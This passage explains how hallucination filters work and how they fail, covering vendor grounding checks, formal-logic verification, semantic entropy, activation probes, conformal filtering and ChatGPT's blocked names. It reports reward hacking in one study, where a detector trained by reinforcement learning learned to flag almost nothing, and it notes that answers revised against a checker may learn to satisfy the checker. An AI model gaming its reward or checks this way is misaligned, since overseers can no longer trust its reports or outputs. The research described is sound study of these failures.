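Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers such a filter in Bedrock, its service for running language models. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check needs a reference source and the user's question. It gives each answer separate scores for grounding in the source and relevance to the question. Developers can have the filter replace a failing answer with a standard message or only report the failure (AWS, *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*). AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* uses 0.6 as an example threshold for both scores and warns that higher thresholds block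 more responses.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a similar check with two modes. The faster mode only reports whether the text is grounded, and the slower one explains what is wrong with each unsupported segment. An optional correction feature, still in preview, rewrites those segments to match the source. The interest-rate claim above is one of Microsoft's examples, and the feature changes it to "The interest rate is 4.5%."

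The corrected sentence no longer includes the date. If the bank raised its rate to 5% after July 2024, the filter has replaced a true answer with a false one. Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources accurate and up to date. According to The Decoder, Microsoft also cautions that correction makes answers more consistent with the sources but does not guarantee accuracy.

Google's check accepts up to 200 passages of up to 10,000 characters each, according to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*. It returns citations for the claims and a support score for the answer. A higher score means that the passages support a larger fraction of the claims, according to Google Cloud's reference page *Method*. Such a score can hide a serious error. If the passages support 19 of 20 claims, the fraction is 95% whether the remaining claim gives a wrong middle name or a wrong drug dose.

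### Why false alarms can outnumber caught errors

If a detector that is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, it catches 45 false claims and misses 5. It also flags 95 of the 950 true claims, so about two-thirds of its warnings are wrong. The table uses invented but plausible rates to compare this detector's threshold with a looser and a stricter one.

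| Threshold | False claims caught | False claims passed | True claims flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (catches 70%, flags 2% of true claims) | 35 | 15 | 19 | 65% |
| Middle (catches 90%, flags 10%) | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| Stricter (catches 96%, flags 20%) | 48 | 2 | 190 | 20% |

The middle setting is still useful, because only 0.6% of the claims that pass are false, compared with 5% before filtering. The stricter setting catches three more errors but also flags 95 more true claims, or about 32 for each extra error. If the program deletes whatever it flags, the stricter setting is worthwhile only when one error does more harm than losing about 32 true claims.

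When a language model makes fewer false claims, a larger share of the claims flagged are false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same 90% detector would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag 99 true ones.

False alarms do even more damage when a filter blocks a whole answer over a single flagged claim. If the detector has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each true claim, an answer made up of 20 true claims has only a 12% chance of passing. To let 90% of such answers through, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one true claim in 190.

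### How accurate are detectors?

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Apple, tested whether models can find the exact words that a source doesn't support. Their ICLR 2026 paper, *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, uses RAGTruth, a 2023 benchmark in which people marked the unsupported words in model-written summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data.

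Precision in this test is the share of the flagged text that people had also marked, and recall is the share of the marked text that the detector flagged. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. The table shows averages over the three kinds of text.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.0% | 71.2% | 42.2 |
| o3 | 43.2% | 63.0% | 51.2 |
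| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 26.2% | 12.3% | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 54.1% | 47.0% | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 51.2% | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 56.1% | 58.3 |

GPT-5 found most of the unsupported text, but 70% of what it flagged was text that people had not marked. Some of that 70% may come from GPT-5 flagging longer passages than people did, such as a whole sentence where people marked two words. The best detector missed 44% of the unsupported text. The texts come from models from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may make errors that are harder to spot.

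### Training a detector with a reward

Su and colleagues first found that asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason before flagging anything didn't help when it made only one attempt, but helped a lot when it made many and they kept the best. Reasoning could therefore sometimes lead the model to flag the right words, which gave reinforcement learning correct attempts to reward.

The reward is the F1 score for the flagged words, or 1 if the text has no unsupported words and the detector flags nothing. When trained on this reward with GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, the detector learned to flag less and less, because flagging nothing earns the full reward on a clean text and does no worse on a flawed text than flagging the wrong words, which also earns 0. Precision stayed high during training, but recall fell. This is reward hacking, and it is dangerous in a filter because a detector that rarely flags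 anything looks reliable unless someone checks what it missed.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would cancel any cut in the reward for correctly flagging nothing. Su and colleagues therefore halved the advantages on all clean texts after that division. Recall rose from 47.3% to 51.2%, and precision fell from 64.9% to 62.9%. A variant that dropped the division and halved the reward for correctly flagging nothing had an F1 of 54.7, against 55.9 for halving the advantages, so the choice between these fixes may not matter much.

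The trained detector also did fairly well on kinds of text missing from its training data. When the researchers left one of the three tasks out of training and then tested on it, the 7-billion-parameter detector was competitive with GPT-5. A company could therefore run a small, cheap detector instead of sending every answer to a large model.

The detector's explanations are less convincing. In one example, a model-written description of a restaurant mentioned catering, which was not in the restaurant's record. The trained model flagged this claim, which the untrained model had missed. Su and colleagues call the trained model's reasoning "genuine, faithful, and semantically grounded", but in the reasoning they print, the model only calls the claim inconsistent and suggests a typing error, without mentioning that the record doesn't list catering. Even when a flag is correct, a poor explanation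 matters if a reviewer relies on it to decide quickly.

### From a written policy to formal rules

AWS also sells a filter that uses formal logic instead of a support score. Its Automated Reasoning checks are for written rules, such as a staff handbook or a refund policy. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, full-time employees can take parental leave after more than 12 months. A language model turns this into three variables and a rule:

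if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave

An employee who has worked full-time for 18 months asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that the employee is eligible. Language models translate the exchange into premises (isFullTime is true, tenureMonths is 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave is true). A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, then tests them against the rule. The claim follows from the premises and the rule, so the result is "valid".

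An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the system in detail. Most of them work at AWS. Three language models translate each exchange separately, and the solver tests whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, all three must agree. There are four main results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The claim must be true, given the rules and premises |
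| Invalid | The claim must be false |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on facts not stated |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |

If the translations disagree, the system reports an ambiguity instead. It never blocks an answer itself. AWS suggests that the developer's program ask the user for clarification if the result is satisfiable or ambiguous, and rewrite and recheck the answer if it fails in any other way.

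The solver is most useful when several rules interact. An and colleagues invented a park with a $50 admission fee, reduced by a quarter in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 fee for processing the discount, and a 10% tax is added at the end. Visitors can pay part of the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but using them limits the discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in low season, and the chatbot answers no.

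The visit costs $35.75 without credits, but the solver found that the visitor can get in for $35.34 by spending $9 on $15 of credits. It therefore returned "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer, which looks right if credits are ignored.

Even this example depends on how the system translates one phrase. The policy applies the tax to "the final expense", which the researchers take to be the $32.13 the visitor spends before tax. If the park meant the full fee of $38.13, the same purchase would cost $35.94 and exceed the budget. The solver's arithmetic is correct under either reading, but it doesn't show which one the park intended.

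### What the advertised 99% covers

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the launch of Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) words the accuracy claim as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". A customer could easily take this to mean that the filter recognises 99 out of 100 correct answers.

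An and colleagues got very different results. They took questions about written documents, with human-labelled answers, and made wrong versions by removing conditions, negating claims or combining contradictory conditions. They ran 563 question-answer pairs three times each, for 1,689 decisions. When all three translations had to agree, the system approved 169 of 1,131 correct answers (14.9%) and 10 of 558 bad ones (1.8%).

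The figure above 99% is what they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

A filter that approved nothing would score 100%. The system approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. Of all its decisions, 42.4% were right, which is the usual measure of accuracy. AWS published its claim in August 2025, before the paper's first version in November, so the advertised figure may come from another test. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the claim to "unambiguous translations".

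An and colleagues defend the low approval rate by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than a delay. If a chatbot wrongly promises a customer a refund, the company may have to pay it, whereas an unapproved answer can be revised or passed to an employee.

They also tested other checkers on the same questions. MiniCheck and RefChecker compare claims with a source, and SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistency between repeated answers. The table applies the measured rates to 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong.

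| Check | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning, three translations agree | 49 | 1 | 808 |
| Automated Reasoning, one translation | 48 | 2 | 684 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 46 | 4 | 428 |
| RefChecker | 38 | 12 | 228 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 39 | 11 | 130 |
| MiniCheck | 33 | 17 | 149 |

None of these checks was right 90% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, so the earlier calculation assumed too accurate a detector for this kind of question. The comparison comes from a company that sells one of the products, and An and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial errors may differ from those models make in practice.

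### Where translation into logic fails

AWS warns that the translation step may contain errors because language models perform it. Vague variable descriptions are one cause. For example, if the description of tenureMonths doesn't mention units, a model may fail to convert "2 years" into 24 months.

Another cause is a missing variable. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the system might mark this as valid. A "valid" result also covers only the parts of an answer that the system could translate. The system lists the rest separately, and a developer who ignores that list may approve unchecked claims.

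Exceptions are hard to handle when they appear far from the general rule. An early section of Ryanair's refund policy rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel although their flight operated. A later section makes exceptions, such as for passengers the airline refused to board. The system turned both sections into strict rules, found that they conflicted, and labelled a correct answer about such a passenger "impossible".

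That error was visible because the solver reported a contradiction, but other errors leave the verdict unchanged. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows that reversing a "greater than" sign can change a formula's meaning while leaving it satisfiable, so the verdict cannot reveal the mistake. Comparing three translations helps only if the models make different mistakes. A confidence score of 1.0 means that all the models agreed, possibly on a wrong reading.

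### When the source is missing or wrong

A grounding check assumes that the supplied text is correct. If a company's handbook contains an error, the filter will pass answers that repeat it and flag answers that correct it. Checking that a cited document exists is also not enough, because a real document may not support the claim.

A more ordinary problem is that filters reject true claims when the supporting source is missing. A claim that a bank allows early repayment without a fee may be true, but it fails the check if the retrieved page covers only interest rates. The developer can supply more pages, but a longer source takes more time to check and gives the checker more chances to match a claim with the wrong passage. A model that answers only from the supplied text will have fewer claims flagged, but it will leave out true information it learned in training.

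### Rewriting an answer until it passes

An and colleagues tested whether their system's findings could be used to improve answers as well as reject them. On policies from six businesses, the system rated 9% of a language model's answers valid at first and 46% after three rounds of revision with its feedback. Most of the gain came from answers that had left out a condition. The model could add the condition once the solver supplied one case where the answer was true and one where it was false.

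Those figures are the system's own verdicts, and a model that revises an answer until a checker accepts it may learn what satisfies the checker. An and colleagues' best evidence on this comes from 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the source. For each checker, a model revised its answers for up to ten rounds. Two versions of a judge from FACTS Grounding eventually approved an answer to all 14, a panel of three language-model judges approved answers to 9, and Automated Reasoning approved an answer to one. The sample is small, but revising against a checker has the same risk as training against a detector, even though no weights change.

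### Several checkers, human reviewers and narrow subjects

*Position* (2026), a paper on constraint reasoning, argues that a checker that is itself a learned model can offer only a probabilistic guarantee. Using several such checkers works well only if they make different errors.

In Amazon's test, a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge approved 6.3% of the bad answers. When three judges had to agree, they approved 5.4%, evidently because they failed on mostly the same answers. Three judges with the same error rate but independent errors would all have approved only 0.025%.

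Comparing logical translations worked better. Requiring three translations to agree cut the share of bad answers approved from 4.8% to 1.8%. But it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169, a loss of about nine for each wrong approval avoided. With three model calls, the average delay is 5 to 15 seconds, and the product can't start showing an answer until the check has processed all of it. AWS charges for every check, whatever the result.

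Human reviewers can catch errors that models share, but false alarms take up much of their time. With the 90% detector, they would read 140 flagged claims to find 45 errors. With Automated Reasoning at the rates in Amazon's test, they would read 857 of every 1,000 answers. At $4 each, which is Min and colleagues' estimate for checking a biography, those reviews would cost about $3,400.

People can instead check the rules once, before customers ask questions. In the Ryanair case, several hours of work on the formal policy raised the share of correct answers the system approved from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test had only 62 questions, and the reviewers had used some of them while revising the policy, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

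This works best for narrow subjects, where the rules are few and rarely change. AWS advises customers to limit each policy to one subject, such as staff benefits or loan eligibility. Checking becomes a major task for larger documents. When An and colleagues translated a 274-page document, they got 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables to review.

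## Can a filter detect made-up answers without a source?

Without a source to check an answer against, a filter can look for signs of guessing by asking the model the same question several times. A model usually repeats a fact it has learned, but the details it invents tend to change. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, but it would almost certainly name Paris as the capital of France every time.

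SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) was an early filter that works without a source. It samples several responses to one prompt and measures how much they agree, for example by counting shared words or by having another model look for contradictions. It needs only the model's text, so it works even with a chatbot whose internal workings are hidden.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) look for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When asked what the drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model might name the right variant of a protein on one attempt and a wrong variant on the next. The researchers compare the meanings of answers because two answers can share few words and still agree.

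The model first answers the question ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to differ. A program then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge this. Finally, the program computes the entropy over the groups, a measure of how spread out they are:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is each group's probability, and the sum runs over all groups. If the model's probabilities are hidden, the program can instead use each group's share of the ten answers, which worked about as well.

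Suppose seven of ten answers give 1931, two give 1934 and one gives 1929. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. The table compares this with other splits.

| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

A filter withholds or flags an answer if the entropy of the sampled answers is above a chosen threshold. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, so they pass the filter even if all ten are wrong. Entropy can also be lower when the most common answer has less support. For example, ten answers split 5 and 5 have lower entropy than ten split 7, 2 and 1.

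Grouping can go wrong too. Llama 2 was asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes generated 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The year doesn't imply the day, so the program put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

To check biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each one into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The model that wrote the biography then answered each question three times, and the program computed the entropy of those answers together with the claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

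### Results on older and newer models

The original tests covered six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, meaning a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one about 79% of the time. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

Those models are now several generations old. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports these AUROC values for semantic entropy on newer small models:

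| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | Medical questions (MedicalQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The method still works on trivia but is weaker on medical questions, where errors may matter more. On MedicalQA, Llama's semantic entropy did no better than the probability the model assigned to a single answer, which takes no extra sampling.

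Results can be weaker still. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-4.1, on eight datasets. For one model, the version of semantic entropy that counts answers scored 0.76 on TriviaQA but only 0.53 on school mathematics, and averaged 0.63. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for versions of SelfCheckGPT, compared with 0.82 for its own method, which combines 31 signals. Both papers promote rival methods, so there was little incentive to get the best results from semantic entropy.

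A detector's score also depends on how researchers mark the answers. Many studies used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, which can mark a correct answer wrong because its wording differs from the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that several detectors' scores fell sharply when a language model judged correctness instead. This criticism applies less to Farquhar and colleagues, who checked their automatic marking against human judgments.

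### The cost of asking ten times

Generating ten extra answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating the response alone. Grouping the answers adds to this, because if all ten differ, the program has to compare up to 45 pairs, checking whether each answer in a pair implies the other. A biography with 30 claims requires 180 extra answers if the program asks two questions per claim and generates three new answers to each question.

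*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a statistical model that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance, or about six instead of ten. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations on a single answer, so the product doesn't need repeated sampling when in use.

The saving can reduce accuracy. In the tests on Llama 3.2 3B, such a probe scored 0.72 on trivia, while semantic entropy scored 0.88. The gap was smaller on biomedical questions, where the probe scored 0.70 and semantic entropy 0.74.

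### Reading uncertainty from activations

Developers can also train probes on answers that people or another model have labelled, so that the probes predict directly whether an answer is false, as Goodfire did for its rewards. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applies such probes to long answers, where repeated sampling takes the most computation.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on up to 12 open models and found that four of the six common benchmarks it examined put both the correct answer and the false one in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a program that only compared the wording of the two answers scored 0.98 without reading any activations. A detector with a similar score may therefore have learned how false answers are worded rather than how a model behaves when it is guessing.

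On HaluBench, which does not have this flaw, the two kinds of probe trained on labelled answers averaged about 0.88 across the 12 models. Detectors that used no labels performed close to chance. But an automatic judge supplied the labels, so the probes may partly have learned that judge's tendencies. The simpler probe took about a tenth of a second per answer, while SelfCheckGPT needed ten extra runs of the model.

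In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, no detector scored above 0.57 on RAGTruth, the set of source-based answers from the previous section. They call the benchmark unsolved, but *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a score of 0.86 for its probe there, averaged across task types. The difference may come from the amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on only 400 RAGTruth answers, while one of their probes took about 49,000 numbers per answer as input from the largest models.

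Probes don't work reliably on new subjects. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simple probe performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports nearly random performance outside the training data for both simple probes and more elaborate detectors.

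Other results are better. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports an AUROC of at least 0.66 on unseen datasets. *HACK* (2025) found that performance fell by less than 5% when the researchers changed the style of prompt that provoked the hallucinations. This was an easier test because the kind of error stayed the same. Developers can therefore expect a probe to keep working more often with a new style of prompt than with a new subject, and should test it on the questions users will ask.

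A new model usually needs a new probe, because two models represent the same text with different numbers. *Grounding Probes* partly avoids this problem by having a separate model read the answer and applying the probe to that model's activations. The filter can then judge answers from a closed model, and the developer needs a new probe only when the reading model changes. Collecting activations for a new probe takes less than an hour on one high-end processor.

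### Errors that repeat

A model can learn a false statement as firmly as a true one, for example when the training text repeats a misconception. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover such errors. To measure how much this matters, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared detectors on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer.

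The table shows the range of AUROC values for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |

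Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition. Repeated errors have an entropy close to zero, while some correct answers vary, so the filter can rate the errors as safer than those correct answers. The lower scores for probes are more informative because they don't follow from a definition. Repeated errors evidently look more like knowledge in the model's internal states too.

In the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, at sizes from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer as models grew, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A filter based on disagreement will therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors, because a greater proportion of them are repeated.

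A second model helps because it often makes different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues had a second model read each answer and combined a probe on that model with a probe on the original one. When trained and tested on different datasets, the combined probes scored 0.79–0.88 on self-consistent errors, up from 0.69–0.79.

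Part of this gain probably comes from using a larger model that contains more knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself. But adding a model with only 3 billion parameters also raised the score slightly, to between 0.84 and 0.85, so the second model does not have to be larger to help.

### Does post-training make wrong answers agree?

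Reinforcement learning could make a model repeat errors more often by concentrating its answers on those that get the highest reward. In the earlier bridge example, the model's initial 70–30 split between the two dates has a semantic entropy of 0.61. Once training has made the model give the wrong date almost every time, the entropy falls nearly to zero and the filter no longer flags the answer.

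*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, measured how often ten sampled answers to the same question all fell into one group. This happened on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. In a second model family, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after direct preference optimization.

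The size of the effect depends heavily on how the model was trained. For Tülu 3, whose post-training included preference training and rewards for verifiably correct answers, the share was only 0.5%. The size also depends on how the program groups answers. On 790 TruthfulQA questions, a post-trained model's samples formed a single group for 40% of questions when Liu compared pairs of neighbouring words, and for 79% with a looser measure of similarity.

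Semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.51 on a sample of 200 TruthfulQA questions, hardly better than chance. Post-training is only part of the reason, because TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat consistently however it was trained.

Training that rewards verifiably correct answers can also make errors more consistent. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses to each question from two small models before and after such training. The entropy of the final answers fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never solved. On hard questions, training often made a model converge on a wrong answer. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise links a collapse in entropy to less varied outputs and worse calibration.

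Neither result shows how much worse a hallucination filter becomes. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that falling entropy can also be a good sign, because training may have removed errors instead of valid alternatives. If the model now gives the right answer every time, the filter should let that answer through. A developer has to retest the filter after each round of training to know which has happened.

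Even when all the sampled answers agree, a model can still be uncertain about individual word pieces. In Liu's tests, the average uncertainty about the next piece had an AUROC of 0.60 on questions where all ten answers formed one group. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses the model's raw scores for word pieces for the same reason. Liu cites a 13% gain for it over semantic entropy on such questions, but semantic entropy is at chance there, so the improved signal is still weak.

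Uncertainty about word pieces worked better on school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.72. When the model answered only the half of the questions it was most certain about, its accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2%. Per hundred questions, it lost about 38 correct answers and avoided 12 errors, or 3.1 correct answers lost for each error avoided. Refusing at random would have lost 5.4 correct answers for each error avoided.

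### Removing claims until the rest is reliable

All these detectors produce a score, and the developer has to choose a threshold. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to choose one so that a stated share of answers contain no errors. The method applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set limits on future ones.

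People first check every claim in a set of calibration answers. Each claim also gets a confidence score, such as the number of times it recurs in five other answers to the same question. For each calibration answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. If the only false claim recurs twice, the program keeps only claims that recur at least three times.

With n calibration answers and an allowed failure rate α, the program sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and picks number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 50 answers and α = 20%, it picks the 41st. It then removes every claim below this threshold from new answers. The guarantee is:

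probability that every remaining claim is right ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the new question and the calibration questions were equally likely to come in any order (exchangeability). If so, the threshold the new answer needs is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 51st, and the chance that it is no higher than the 41st calibration threshold is 41/51, or just over 80%.

The 80% figure is an average over questions and calibration sets, so the chance of being free of error may be higher or lower for a particular answer or kind of question. Stricter guarantees also need more checked answers, because with n checked answers, α cannot be below 1/(n + 1). A 99% guarantee needs at least 99.

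An empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random. Bad scores only make the program delete more, and so do consistent errors. If a false claim recurs in all five other answers, removing it requires a threshold above the highest possible score, which deletes every claim in the answer. If more than a fifth of the calibration answers contained such a claim, an 80% guarantee based on these counts alone would delete every claim in every new answer too.

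Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, the filter removed around half of the claims, and the share of answers without errors rose from about 25% to 80%. Removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points on everyday questions, and removing about a tenth gave a similar gain on mathematics. When the researchers calibrated on 25 questions and tested on the other 25, the results averaged close to the target, with a standard deviation of about nine points across random splits.

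Filtering can remove information that users want. For example, when asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name. The filtered answer described only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, so a user looking for the American football player would learn nothing about him.

The guarantee can fail when a developer changes the model without recalibrating the filter. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4, applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, and concluded that the filtering is not robust to such differences. New subjects can also break the assumption behind the guarantee, just as they can make a probe unreliable.

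Deleting single claims also works badly for proofs, because a later step may depend on a claim that the filter removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning. Mohri and Hashimoto prove a weaker guarantee, which requires only a chosen fraction of an answer's claims to be right, but they found that it gained little.

### Why labelled falsehoods matter

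Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector can succeed at all. In their game, an adversary picks a set K of true statements from a known list of possible sets. The detector sees the statements in K one at a time and can check whether the model would output any given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always judges correctly whether all the model's outputs are in K.

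Their first theorem is that detection is possible exactly when a learner could work out K from true examples alone. Few collections of sets allow that. Suppose K is either all the whole numbers or only those up to some limit, and the model outputs every whole number. A detector that has been given 1 to 1,000 as examples cannot determine whether the limit is 1,000, in which case the model hallucinates, or whether there is no limit, in which case it does not.

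An adversary can repeat old numbers until the detector says "hallucinates", then reveal new ones until it says "does not", and continue like this forever. The detector never settles on a verdict. (The paper uses a different illustration, in which the possible sets are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. That case is actually solvable, because the smallest number shown eventually identifies the set.)

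In the second theorem, the detector receives every possible statement, labelled true or false. It can then succeed for any countable list of sets, by reporting a hallucination as soon as it sees a statement labelled false that the model would output. If the limit is 1,000, the number 1,001 eventually appears with the label "false", and the detector catches the model. Without labels, the detector cannot tell a false statement from a true one that it has not seen yet.

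Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training on human feedback. But the labels in their theorem mark whether a statement is true, while RLHF records which answer people prefer, and they can prefer a false one. The first theorem rules out a detector that is eventually right about every possible model, but semantic entropy is worth using even if it catches only some errors.

The second theorem doesn't establish how many labels a detector needs, and it assumes that every label is correct. Its detector also tests a whole model, flagging the model once a known falsehood appears among its outputs. An output filter has to classify individual statements that nobody has labelled, so it must generalise from known falsehoods, and probes often fail to do that on new subjects.

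## What happens when companies block names, topics or whole features?

The filters described so far check an answer by looking for a source that supports it or for signs that the model is guessing. A block instead stops any output that matches a rule, such as a ban on a person's name or a particular search query, or it removes a whole feature. Blocks are fast and predictable, but they don't check whether an answer is true, so they stop true answers as well as false ones.

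### The names ChatGPT would not produce

In late 2024, users found six names that made ChatGPT fail. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists them as Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza. According to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*, typing one of these names anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced an error message and ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left failed too. That prompt doesn't contain the name, so the rule apparently applied to ChatGPT's answers.

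Willison (2024) noted that the problem affected only the ChatGPT apps. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) could still get the names, so OpenAI had probably put the block in the product rather than in the model.

At least two of the six men had complained about false statements. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. TechSpot reports that he was actually a whistleblower. About a month after his threat, a reader told Techdirt that Hood's name broke ChatGPT. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that the chatbot defamed him and then, for more than a year, gave an error to anyone who asked about him.

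The reasons for the other blocks are less clear. Willison, citing Ars Technica, says many of the names belong to people who had complained of defamation. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name* suggests privacy as a possible link, and Sandra Wachter of Oxford University told its reporter that legal worries might have played a part. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which David Mayer the rule was for. Turley lists an English professor of that name, while The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* mentions the heir David Mayer de Rothschild.

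OpenAI explained little about the blocks. Willison reports that the company settled with Hood out of court, and TechSpot reports that it agreed to filter out the false claims about him. According to ZME Science, Mayer's name worked again less than a day after a fix was promised, but OpenAI did not give a cause. The other five names still failed. These reports date from December 2024, so they don't show whether any of the blocks remain.

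The rule also affected everyone who shared a name with one of the six. Another Brian Hood could not have asked ChatGPT to improve a CV with his name on it, and his colleagues could not have pasted in an email he had signed. Someone could also have hidden a blocked name in a document to stop other people from using ChatGPT on it.

OpenAI's reported promise to Hood covered only false claims, but the rule stopped every mention of him. A program can easily match a name, but it can't list every wording of a false claim about bribery. A filter that judged claims could in principle have let through the statement that Hood was a whistleblower.

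### Hiding false personal data or correcting it

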